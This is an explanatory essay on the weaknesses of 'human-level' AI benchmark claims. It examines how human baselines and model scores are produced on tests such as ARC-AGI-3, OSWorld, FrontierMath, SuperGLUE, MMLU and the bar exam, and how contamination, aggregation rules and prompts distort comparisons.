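# Why human-level test scores are an unreliable measure of AI capability

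## What a "human-level" claim says

AI developers measure their systems with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as five hundred school algebra problems with a point for each right answer. Most systems tested this way today are language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. These are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that produce answers, code or actions in response to a prompt. Researchers sometimes give the benchmark to people too, and those people's score, under whatever conditions they worked in, is the human baseline. If twenty teachers average 82% on the algebra problems in an hour, the baseline is 82%, and a model that scores 82% or better is "human-level" on that benchmark.

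The phrase "human-level" matters because readers take it to describe more than a test score. They conclude that the model can do algebra as well as a teacher can. Getting from the score to that conclusion takes several steps, and a claim from 2026 includes all of them.

### Five steps in one claim

In September 2026 OpenAI released a language model called GPT-6 Astra and announced, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that it had scored 99.9% on a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules, and even the goal, by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it earlier in the year, every leading model it tested scored below 1%, as R&D World reported. Now the foundation wrote, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that by the benchmark's measure of efficiency Astra had "matched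 and surpassed human parity". Taken apart, the claim looks like this:

1. Somebody chooses a test. ARC Prize chose unfamiliar games because it defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.
2. People get a score. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes sessions with 458 members of the public; the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it.
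3. A model gets a score. Astra got 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software around it, and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next.
4. Somebody compares the scores. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.
5. Somebody infers an ability, in this case the ability to learn an unfamiliar task about as efficiently as people do.

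The test, the scores and the comparison behind a "human-level" claim are documented, but the ability is inferred, and some people infer it much more boldly than others. ARC Prize called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because its games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the world. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) were bolder in a comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, which they subtitled "The evidence is clear". According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the bolder approach is more common, and when a model does well on a benchmark of mathematics problems, AI researchers mostly credit it with mathematical reasoning without investigating further.

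A mistake at any one step can make the conclusion wrong, even if the other steps are sound. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026) reported that an earlier model had completed 75.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". The model's score is higher, but the human score came from a 2024 study of an earlier version of the test. Concluding that the model uses a computer better than people do would also take a further argument.

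### Why people are the yardstick

With so much room for error, one might ask why anybody bothers with the human comparison. The main reason is that a raw score has no meaning by itself. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, describes a study in which Mercor, a company that builds benchmarks, hired twelve licensed accountants to do four month-end accounting exercises. They averaged about 37%. That looks like a failing grade, until one learns that the people who wrote the exercises had expected 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one, since a single overlooked figure could wreck an entire answer. Without the accountants, nobody could tell whether a model at 40% was floundering or ahead of the average junior. (Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, scored 100% on all twenty of its attempts.)

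Human-level scores also seem trustworthy because the exams that universities and licensing boards use to sort people work tolerably well. Someone who passes a medical licensing exam has usually learned a great deal of medicine that the exam didn't cover, and a few well-chosen questions can expose someone who hasn't. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her NeurIPS 2025 talk, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues against giving a model with the same marks the same credit. She says a test can be reasonably good for humans and still rest on assumptions that fail for a system with very unhuman capacities for memorization.

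Still, public benchmarks are better than the obvious alternative, in which a person asks a model a few science questions and forms an impression that nobody else can check. With a public benchmark, a second team can at least repeat the measurement.

### The name on the benchmark

In 2024 *Nature* ran the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks", based on a Stanford University report that showed AI systems near or above the human baseline on benchmarks with labels like "reading comprehension" and "visual commonsense reasoning". Mitchell (2024), in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, replied that a system can surpass people on a benchmark named after a general ability without surpassing them at that ability. She calls such a name a "wishful mnemonic", meaning that it describes what the benchmark's makers hoped to measure.

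She gave four reasons why the hope might fail. The questions may have been in the model's training material, which researchers call contamination. The training material may have included similar questions, so that the model can answer by resemblance. The questions may contain accidental clues. One image classifier, for example, learned to spot malignant skin cancers partly by looking for a ruler in the photograph, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Finally, a model's score may not correlate with success outside the test as a person's does.

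The systems behind that headline are long obsolete, but the wording is still in use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the current edition of the same report, again describes AI capability as "surpassing human-level performance". Mitchell's point still holds as models improve, because a stronger model does not repair the link between a test and an ability. The accounting study shows this with a model from 2026. Its title says that AI "Now Outperforms Junior Accountants", but Barton explains in the text that the exercises covered searching through files and following detailed instructions, which models are best at, and left out client communication and knowing what to ask.

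Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A written quiz on road signs has good construct validity as a test of knowing road signs but poor validity as a test of driving. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where researchers needed tests for things like personality that nobody can inspect directly. They learned to check whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability, whether scores predict what people later do in real settings, and whether scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same thing but not with scores on tests of other things.

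The research group Epoch AI did such a check on OSWorld, going through all 361 tasks of a recent version, and found that many need less clicking around a screen than the term "computer use" suggests. About 15% need only a terminal, the window for typed commands, and in a further 30% typed commands and short programs can replace much of the clicking. In many tasks, the hardest part was guessing what an ambiguous instruction meant, and about a tenth of the tasks had serious errors. Epoch AI still judged that much of the rise in scores reflects real improvement at using computers. That seems fair, because construct validity is a matter of degree and these flaws don't leave OSWorld without any.

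### Human-level and human-like

Two test-takers can also reach equal scores in different ways. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two terms that people use interchangeably in casual writing. A system is human-level if it matches or exceeds people's accuracy. It is human-like if its pattern of answers resembles theirs, including which questions it gets wrong, where it is unsure and how its responses vary. A pocket calculator is far above human level at long division but not at all human-like, because it never makes human mistakes such as forgetting to carry.

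Neither property implies the other, and they can even conflict. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine existing benchmarks on matters such as irony, morality and social situations. On average, the participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a task that asks whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, slightly less than chance. A model with a perfect score on that task would easily beat the human baseline but disagree with the participants more often than not.

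On tests with clearly right or wrong answers, people and models differ in how their failures are spread across tasks. The human score in *OSWorld* (2024) came from computer science students who had never used the software, and they did about equally well in every category, from 70.5% on everyday applications to 75.0% on operating-system tasks. In one set-up, GPT-4o, a leading model that year, completed 42% of the operating-system tasks and 6% of the office tasks. Models have since improved greatly, and Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% overall in August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). An overall score doesn't show whether the remaining failures are spread as evenly as the students' were.

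People and models may also complete the same task in different ways. Most people would click and drag to fill a spreadsheet's blank cells with the value above, while a model may write a short program that edits the file directly. OSWorld gives the program full marks because it scores only the final state of the machine. That is fine if the goal is to fill the spreadsheet, but an observer can't predict much about how the model will fail from how people fail at spreadsheets.

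### What a single score leaves out

Two people with the same test score may know very different things. A tour guide might be able to answer one question about each of forty cathedrals, and a stonemason forty questions about one of them. The guide has breadth, which is the number of subjects on which a test-taker can answer questions at a given level. The mason has depth, which is how far answers stay accurate as questions on one subject go further, build on each other or challenge earlier answers. The guide would score higher on a quiz with one question per cathedral. Most people know from experience with others what such a quiz can and cannot reveal about a person, but a model may combine breadth and depth in proportions nobody has met in a person.

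Longer tasks are one way to test for depth. The students took a median of 112 seconds to complete an original OSWorld task. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, tasks in the successor benchmark take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. A high score on the two-minute tasks is weak evidence of how well an AI will do on tasks about fifty times as long, where an early mistake can carry through to the end.

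Accuracy also doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely a test-taker's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, but one's stated confidence is 60% and the other's is 95%. They get the same benchmark score, but the second is a much worse adviser because its users will not think to check its answers.

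### Errors in both directions

Test scores can also understate a model's ability. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what a test-taker does on a given occasion, from competence, the underlying ability that the performance is taken to show. A pianist with a bandaged hand performs badly but is as competent as ever. Mitchell's example is the infant who does not look for a toy hidden under a cloth. The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that babies under about nine months do not know that hidden objects still exist, but many later researchers think they do know and lack the memory or coordination to search.

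Mitchell's own group found that accuracy both overrated and underrated models' grasp of the concepts in one set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The group asked people and three models, including OpenAI's o3, to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When people got the grid right, they gave the intended rule about 90% of the time. For models working from a text version of the puzzles, the figure was about 70%, so accuracy overrated their grasp. The rest of their correct grids came with wrong or unintended rules, some of them about the digits that stood for colours in the text. When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, they scored poorly, but in some cases a model stated the right rule and failed to apply it because it had misjudged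 the size of the grid. In those cases, accuracy underrated the model's grasp. Scores on the original puzzles have kept rising since, to 98.5% for GPT-6 Astra on the first ARC-AGI test, but the percentage of correct grids does not show which rules the models used.

Test scores can underrate a model, as Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 show. Astra scored 62.7% when the software discarded its reasoning between requests, and 99.9% once the software stopped doing so. A reader who had seen only the lower score would have placed the model well behind people at learning new games.

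A flawed comparison with humans does not show that a model lacks ability. Llama-3-generation models, from 2024, did well on standard benchmarks but then struggled with puzzles in invented languages. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) blames weak construct validity for this, but still argues that such puzzles give evidence of real abstraction in models. With newer systems, some of the evidence comes from outside benchmarks and does not depend on a human baseline. For more than a decade, the best result on how closely prime numbers keep occurring was that infinitely many pairs lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that bound to 240, and OpenAI then published a proof, made with Astra's help, that lowers it to 186.

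## How the human score is made

A human baseline depends on which people researchers test, which questions they ask, how much they pay participants, how much time they allow, and how they combine the answers into one number. Changing any of these choices moves the baseline, sometimes by more than the gap between the human and model scores.

Most benchmarks have no human score. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 expert reviewers examined 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 32.4% of the papers compared results with a human baseline, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing scores. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck.

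### Few questions and low pay

Around 2020, two of the best-known tests of language understanding were SuperGLUE and SQuAD. SuperGLUE has ten tasks, such as deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. SQuAD involves finding the words in a Wikipedia paragraph that answer a question. By 2023 the best systems had beaten the human score on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, and the human score had fallen to eighth place on its leaderboard. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined where the human scores on these tests had come from.

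The systems took the full test, but on almost every task the people took only a small part of it. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 100 questions, or about 3% of the test. They got 89% right, and the best of the five leading systems got 92.4%. With only 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the system's 3.4-point lead could be due to which questions the people happened to get.

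Pay varied as much as the samples did. SuperGLUE paid $23.75 an hour for the six tasks on which it collected its own human scores. It took the other four scores from earlier papers, one of which had paid $3.60 an hour for a reading task that needs some common sense. Another paper didn't state its pay, and the people it tested got 18.2% of the answers wrong even though each was a simple true or false. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay made people careless. That's plausible, but nobody reran the tasks at higher pay to check.

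Workers also had little time. For the first SQuAD, they earned $9 an hour and were advised to answer five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each. Someone with ten minutes and a quiet room might well have done better.

All of this makes people look worse than they are. Still, Declerck and colleagues say that without a fair test, nobody can claim either that the systems had overtaken people or that people were still ahead. Those systems were replaced long ago, and the tests are now much harder.

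Harder tests need better-qualified people, who are expensive and sometimes don't exist. MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and nobody is an expert in all 57. The expert baseline people quote for it, 89.8%, is an estimate. For subjects whose questions came from a real exam with published results, Hendrycks and colleagues used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, and for the other subjects they made an educated guess. The crowdworkers who took the test got 34.5%. A model that scored 70% therefore got about twice the measured crowdworker score but was well below the estimated expert score.

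### From several people to one number

Suppose five people each answer 80% of a test's questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Their average score is 80%. If they answer each question by majority vote, they score 94%, because the group is wrong only when at least three of them miss the same question. If a question counts as solved when at least one person gets it right, they score almost 100%. A paper could report any of these three numbers as the human score.

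Benchmark makers have used all of these rules, sometimes within one benchmark. Most SuperGLUE tasks used a majority vote, usually among five people. The task about word meanings instead averaged four people's scores, giving 80%. People still led on that task and three others, and with a vote they would probably have led by more on that one. The first SQuAD treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and marked it against the other workers' answers. If that worker highlighted a slightly longer phrase than the others had, it counted as a human error under strict marking.

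The most generous rule produced the 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of coloured-grid puzzles like those described above. According to Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault, in *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, the 100% means that at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. The average participant solved 66% of the puzzles he or she attempted. Even that may be flattering, because participants earned money for right answers and lost nothing by skipping, so they had every reason to pass over puzzles that looked hard. (Looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds counted as an attempt.)

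Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault call this deceptive, which seems too strong. A benchmark's makers need to know that people can solve every puzzle, and the 100% establishes that. But no individual scored 100%, and a reader who takes it for a typical score will place the typical person at least a third too high on the scale. Their more general complaint is harder to answer, because anyone who reports an average must have had the individual scores and could have published them. Readers could then see whether a model that beats the average by a fifth scored just above the middle of the group or above everyone in it.

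### An afternoon at MIT

In 2025 Epoch AI ran a much more careful comparison, but its human score still came out anywhere from 19% to 52%. The comparison used FrontierMath, a set of 300 problems that Epoch AI had built. They range from upper-undergraduate level to questions that challenge winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

About forty exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts came to MIT and formed eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. The teams could search the internet and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and everyone else got $150 for taking part.

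Epoch AI also deliberately chose problems that favoured the humans. Seven were general problems that a bright undergraduate could attempt, and sixteen were advanced ones in four fields that matched the experts present. The contest was meant to compare reasoning more than knowledge, and no mathematician knows every field that FrontierMath covers, while a model is trained on text about all of them.

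The teams solved 19% of the problems on average, with most solving between 13% and 26%. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the strongest model on FrontierMath, solved 22%. That was more than the average team solved, but less than the 35% of problems that at least one team solved.

The test had only 23 problems, so small differences look large as percentages. The model's 22% is five problems, and the average team's 19% is about four and a half. Epoch AI calls the two scores roughly on par. The teams were also competing for points, and an advanced problem earned twice as many as a general one. The human baseline counts problems solved rather than points, so a team that spent its last hour on one advanced problem instead of two general ones may have been right to do so, but it lowered the baseline.

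The reason for combining the teams is that no team had an expert in all four advanced fields, so the average team score probably understates what a fully staffed team would do. But combining them gives people eight tries at each problem and the model only one, and Epoch AI worried that this gave the people too much of an advantage.

To see how much the extra tries helped, suppose every problem were equally hard and each team had a 19% chance of solving it, regardless of how the others did. One team would miss a given problem 81% of the time, and all eight would miss it about 19% of the time (0.81⁸ ≈ 0.19), so together they would solve about 81% of the problems. They actually solved 35%, or eight out of 23.

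The supposition must therefore be badly wrong, most likely because the problems varied greatly in difficulty. The results suggest that eight problems were within reach of such people in an afternoon and fifteen weren't. An average team solved a little over half of the eight, while eight tries at the other fifteen did no better than one. So the combined score depends less on lucky extra tries than one might fear. But the average depends heavily on which problems Epoch AI picked. If it had swapped five of the fifteen for problems that every team could do, the human baseline would have doubled with no change in the teams' ability.

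The same problems seem to have been hard for people and models. All five problems that o4-mini solved were among the eight that at least one team had solved. If the model's successes had been unrelated to the teams', the chance of that would have been about one in 600. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five. This doesn't show that people and models solved the problems the same way, and Epoch AI raised the possibility that o4-mini had guessed some answers.

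### Adjusting for difficulty

The contest was also harder than the benchmark it came from. Problems from the top difficulty tier made up 70% of the contest but only 40% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI therefore calculated a score for each tier and weighted it by that tier's share of the full benchmark. This raised the average team's score from 19% to about 30%, and the teams' combined score from 35% to 52%.

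Epoch AI doubts its own adjustment because the same method predicts that o4-mini would score about 37% on the full benchmark, but the model scored only 19% when Epoch AI ran it. The easier problems in the contest may have been easy even for their tier. There were also very few of them, with only three from the middle tier, and those three carry 40% of the weight after the adjustment.

Epoch AI suggested a human baseline "somewhere between 30-50%", while noting that people would probably have done better with more time. It expected models to clearly exceed that range by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by October 2025, models had solved 57% of FrontierMath's problems at least once. Like the teams' 52%, this is a combined score, but it draws on far more than eight tries.

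Models have improved a great deal since. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra set a new record on Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks. The same month, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were all still unsolved in August. The human baseline on these problems is zero by construction. There is little room to dispute who was recruited or how much time they had, because any mathematician in the world could have worked on the problems.

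### Ninetieth percentile of whom?

A percentile depends on the group of people a score is compared with. A score at the 90th percentile is higher than 90% of the scores in that group, so the same score can have a different percentile in another group.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that Eric Martinez, a PhD candidate at MIT, argued soon afterwards that the model belonged nearer the 68th percentile. He reached that figure by comparing the same score with a different group of people.

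The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, so people who want one have used charts from Illinois, whose exam was similar. The state holds the exam in February and July. A percentile near 90 fits the February chart, but most people who sit the exam in February are trying again after failing in July, and they score much lower than first-timers. Against the July group, GPT-4 falls to about the 68th percentile. About 23% of July examinees nationally are repeaters as well, so Martinez estimated where the model would stand among first-timers only, and then among first-timers who passed. His estimates for each part of the exam look like this:

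| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February examinees | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July examinees | about 68th | about 86th | about 48th |
| First-time examinees | about 62nd | about 79th | about 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | about 45th | about 69th | about 15th |

(His summary gives 48th for the bottom left figure, and his results section gives 45th.)

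The drop in the last row comes from removing the people who failed. If 62 of 100 first-timers score below GPT-4 and 30 of the 100 fail, removing those 30 leaves 70 people, of whom 32 score below GPT-4. That's 46%, close to Martinez's figure. With the same answers, GPT-4 has gone from comfortably above average to slightly below it.

The last two rows are less certain than the first two. Martinez had no list of first-timers' scores, so he assumed the scores follow a bell curve and estimated its centre and width from published averages and pass rates. He also questioned how the original researchers had graded the essays. VnExpress reported that those researchers rejected his lower percentile.

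The right row depends on what one wants to know. Judging whether GPT-4 would have passed doesn't require a percentile, because its reported score of 298 was well above 270, the most common pass mark. For comparing it with people who go on to practise law, the bottom row is the closest, and the essay column probably matters most, since lawyers write a lot and rarely answer multiple-choice questions. The February row seems useful only for comparing the model with people who have mostly failed once already. GPT-4 is obsolete, and a current model would presumably rank higher in every row, but anyone who quotes its percentile will still need to say which row it comes from.

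### When people disagree with the answer key

People can also lose points for correct answers when the answer key is wrong. A passage in BoolQ, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is that it's bad to wash your hair with it. In another SuperGLUE task, a question asks what affects the motion of an object, and the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false.

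Declerck and colleagues point out that errors in the answer key lower human scores more than machine scores. A system trained on thousands of examples from the same source can learn patterns in how the key was made and so give the official answer without good evidence for it, which someone who just reads the passage can't do.

On questions about social life, the answer key may be wrong in a deeper way, because there may be no single right answer. This makes the result from Ying and colleagues hard to use as a human baseline. They found that participants' agreement with the official labels averaged 69.7%. The study drew 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, and participants answered by moving a slider between 0 and 100 instead of picking an option. On yes-or-no items, an answer counted as yes or no depending on which side of the midpoint the slider was on. Agreement was highest on simple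 ethical questions, at 88%, and lowest on whether a remark is supportive.

One of those remarks was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." Participants gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, but the benchmark's label is "unsupportive". It's hard to see how a participant could have done better without guessing what the label's author had in mind.

The 45% agreement on that task is better than chance. Ying and colleagues assumed chance was 50%, but they sorted the slider positions into three labels (unsupportive, neutral and supportive), and blind guessing among three labels is right only a third of the time. The slider may have lowered agreement on other tasks too, since an answer just on the wrong side of the midpoint counts as fully wrong.

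Even so, a good part of the disagreement looks real. Participants often reported high confidence in middling ratings, and on some items they split into two confident camps. One such item was the remark "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one", which some took as plainly ironic and others as plainly not. (The key says ironic.)

If a benchmark like this reports a human baseline of 70%, the missing 30% is a mixture of careless answers, faulty labels and differences of opinion, and the score doesn't show how much of each there is. The problem is much smaller in mathematics or accounting, where a wrong answer key is a mistake that can be found and fixed. Ying and colleagues don't extend their advice on human-like benchmarks to tests of that kind.

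### A fairer match

In forecasting, no answer key exists yet when the contestants answer. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional human forecasters put probabilities on future events. One question in spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter. A bot is a program built around one or more language models, usually with a news search, so its score also reflects its builder's skill.

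The spring tournament avoided most of the faults described so far. Ten professionals and the bots forecast the same 99 questions. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, so they couldn't copy them. Metaculus picked the ten bots for the bot team by their results on other questions, so lucky guesses on the 99 couldn't get a bot onto the team. It combined each team's forecasts by the same rule, taking the median for yes-or-no questions, and scored both teams the same way.

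The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. By summer, the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points, according to Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The p-value was 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 94% of the time.

That still doesn't prove a tie. Metaculus warned after the spring round that its data were consistent with anything from the bot team being 4.87 points worse than the professionals to it being 2.37 points better. But Metaculus published this uncertainty, and most of it comes from the limited number of questions, which a longer tournament would fix. Adding questions would not have made the scores of the workers paid $3.60 an hour a more reliable measure of human ability.

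Even in this contest, the result depends on how you add up the answers. In spring the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by bigger margins, so the average was nearly even. In summer the two teams were level, yet four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The bot team also included only the best bots. When Wilson combined all 274, they trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

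Metaculus considers comparing teams more rigorous than ranking individuals, because the more contestants a ranking has, the more likely luck is to put one of them in the wrong place. That's a good reason to trust the near-tie as a measurement, but someone deciding whether to replace one excellent forecaster with one bot would still want the individual ranking. And since the humans were a small group of professionals, the result is weak evidence of how bots compare with ordinary people, who would probably do worse.

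### What a report ought to disclose

Most of the problems in this section came to light because someone reread old papers or redid the calculations. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting the details from the start. It covers how AI developers' published model reports describe tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

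To meet STREAM's minimum standard, a developer that uses a human baseline has to report the number of people tested, their qualifications and scores, the time they had and the resources they could use. For full credit, it also has to explain how it recruited and motivated them, how long they spent on a typical question, how uncertain their scores are, and how their test differed from the model's. Calling them "experts" isn't enough, and the developer has to give their field and level of education or experience. If there's no human baseline, the developer has to explain why and offer another way to interpret the model's score, such as a threshold set by a panel of specialists.

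Epoch AI's write-up of the MIT contest would do well under these rules, since it describes the recruitment, prizes, time limit and tools, and how the contest differs from the full benchmark. MMLU's 89.8% would have to be labelled an alternative comparison rather than a human baseline, with an explanation of how much of it is guesswork.

When the human score is too low, a model looks better than it should. In most fields the harm is mostly hype. But in tests of weapons knowledge, the field STREAM covers, McCaslin and colleagues note that a low score can make a model look more dangerous than it is, and a developer might then restrict a harmless system. A human score that is too high would be worse, because it could make a dangerous model look safe.

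STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer could get full credit for describing its experts even if they were three graduate students who had twenty minutes each and no bonus, though readers would at least know whom the model had outscored.

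## How the model's score is made

A model's score depends on as many choices as a person's does. Suppose a benchmark contains a multiple-choice question about contract law. The developer may have trained the model on text that included the question. A tester's program adds instructions, called the prompt, to the question and sends it to the model, which may be allowed to search the web or run code. The model writes a response, up to a length the tester sets. Another program looks for a letter from A to D in the response and checks it against the answer key. The tester may repeat this process many times or run it only once. Any of these steps can raise or lower the model's score relative to a person's.

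### Questions the model has met before

Training data mostly pushes scores up because it can include material related to the test. Most benchmarks are on the internet, where developers collect their training text, whereas people rarely get to read an exam before they sit it. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists several forms of contamination: an exact copy of a question, a reworded copy, the document behind the question, and a later discussion of the benchmark. Each inflates scores to a different degree.

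*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four public base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training. Each model was given a few solved examples and a test question, and was allowed to keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the right answers. It also reproduced a typo, "examble", from the original. It recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, along with the official solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9%.

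The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every recited question as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place among the four models to last, while DeepSeek lost only 1.5 points. The new scores are closer to a lower bound on ability than to an estimate of it, because a model that has memorised a question might have been able to solve it anyway. On HumanEval, ERNIE fell from 100% to under 4%, which surely understates how well it can program.

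Not every contaminated model recites test questions, so researchers also use other checks. A developer can search its own training data. *IronLLM* (2026) describes a developer's search for five-word sequences shared with benchmark questions and for training examples that paraphrased a question. Outsiders usually can't see the data, but with some models they can measure how predictable a piece of text is to the model. If the questions are more predictable in their published order than in a shuffled order, the model was probably trained on the published file. This check misses questions that appeared separately in the training data. Outsiders can also hide part of a question and ask the model to restore it, or reword the question and see whether accuracy falls.

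### What rewording did

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, March 2026) applied three such checks to MMLU, the 57-subject test whose expert baseline was partly guesswork. The study covered six models that were already a little old.

A web search for 513 of the questions, nine from each subject, found both a good part of the question's wording and the correct answer for 13.8% of them. The rate for philosophy was 66.7%, or six questions out of nine. Contamination added an estimated four points or so to accuracy. This figure wasn't measured, but calculated by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and then by 0.4.

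The rewording experiment did measure something. Reddy M and Karmakar took 100 other questions from six subjects and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. One version used different words. The other referred to the main things in the question indirectly, as one might write "the author of *Hamlet*" for Shakespeare. The correct answer was supposed to stay the same. Accuracy changed as follows:

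| Model | Original | Reworded | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

On average, rewording lowered scores by 5.1 points and indirect reference lowered them by 7.0. The two models with the best original scores lost the most, as expected if memory had raised those scores.

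But the rewording may also have made the questions harder. No people took the new versions, so nobody knows how far a human score would have fallen. It's also suspicious that GPT-4o gained almost nine points on questions it had reworded itself. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) found that rewording can make a test harder. On a reworded version of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a short passage, even uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower because the new endings were harder for all models.

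The drops by subject are even less reliable. Scores in law and ethics each fell by 19.8 points, but the breakdown by subject starts from an average of 66.0% and the breakdown by model starts from 61.5%, even though both are supposed to summarise the same answers.

For the last check, Reddy M and Karmakar hid either a word of the question or one of the wrong answers, and asked the models to restore it. By their criteria, this exposed memorisation in 72.5% of cases. They assumed that a model that had not seen the question would almost never succeed, but a fluent reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The models also restored 14% of the hidden wrong answers word for word. That is harder to explain without contamination, although some wrong answers can be worked out from the other options.

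DeepSeek-R1's score of 29.2% is barely better than blind guessing among four options. Reddy M and Karmakar think the model had memorised the gist of MMLU without the wording. A simpler explanation is that the grading program couldn't pick out R1's answers from the long reasoning it wrote before them, which would make the score far too low. R1 was a strong model, yet it never restored a hidden word exactly, while the other five models did so at least half the time.

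Newer models show similar signs. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models work by typing commands, is to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, when asked to list its instructions for this task, gave the exact range of notes that the hidden grading tests allow each voice, though the instructions don't mention any ranges. On 89 programming tasks, the same model's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when the requirements or starting code changed slightly, though some of the altered tasks may be harder.

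Contamination matters more for comparisons with people than for comparisons between models. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models, from the Llama 3 generation and earlier, on original and reworded versions of four benchmarks. The two rankings were nearly identical, and no model moved more than three places. Any contamination seems to have helped these models about equally, so the rankings are still useful for choosing between them. But if contamination adds five points to every model's score, every model also gains five points relative to the human baseline, because contamination doesn't raise people's scores.

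### Prompts, tools and effort

The prompt can raise or lower a model's score. In *Position*, Oh (2026) notes from earlier work that small changes to the prompt's format or to the order of the answer options can change which model ranks first. A developer that tries several prompts and reports the best result will get a flattering score, and a tester who uses one standard prompt for every model may underrate some of them.

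A model can also have an ability but score poorly because it can't answer in the required form. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a test of whether small models can distinguish "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "every child have studied". Researchers can show a model both sentences and ask it to reply with 1 or 2, or they can measure which sentence it assigns the higher probability. Measuring probabilities often revealed grammatical ability that the question missed, because answering the question also requires following the instruction. Today's large models have little trouble with such a simple instruction, but R1's result suggests that answer formats can still cause problems.

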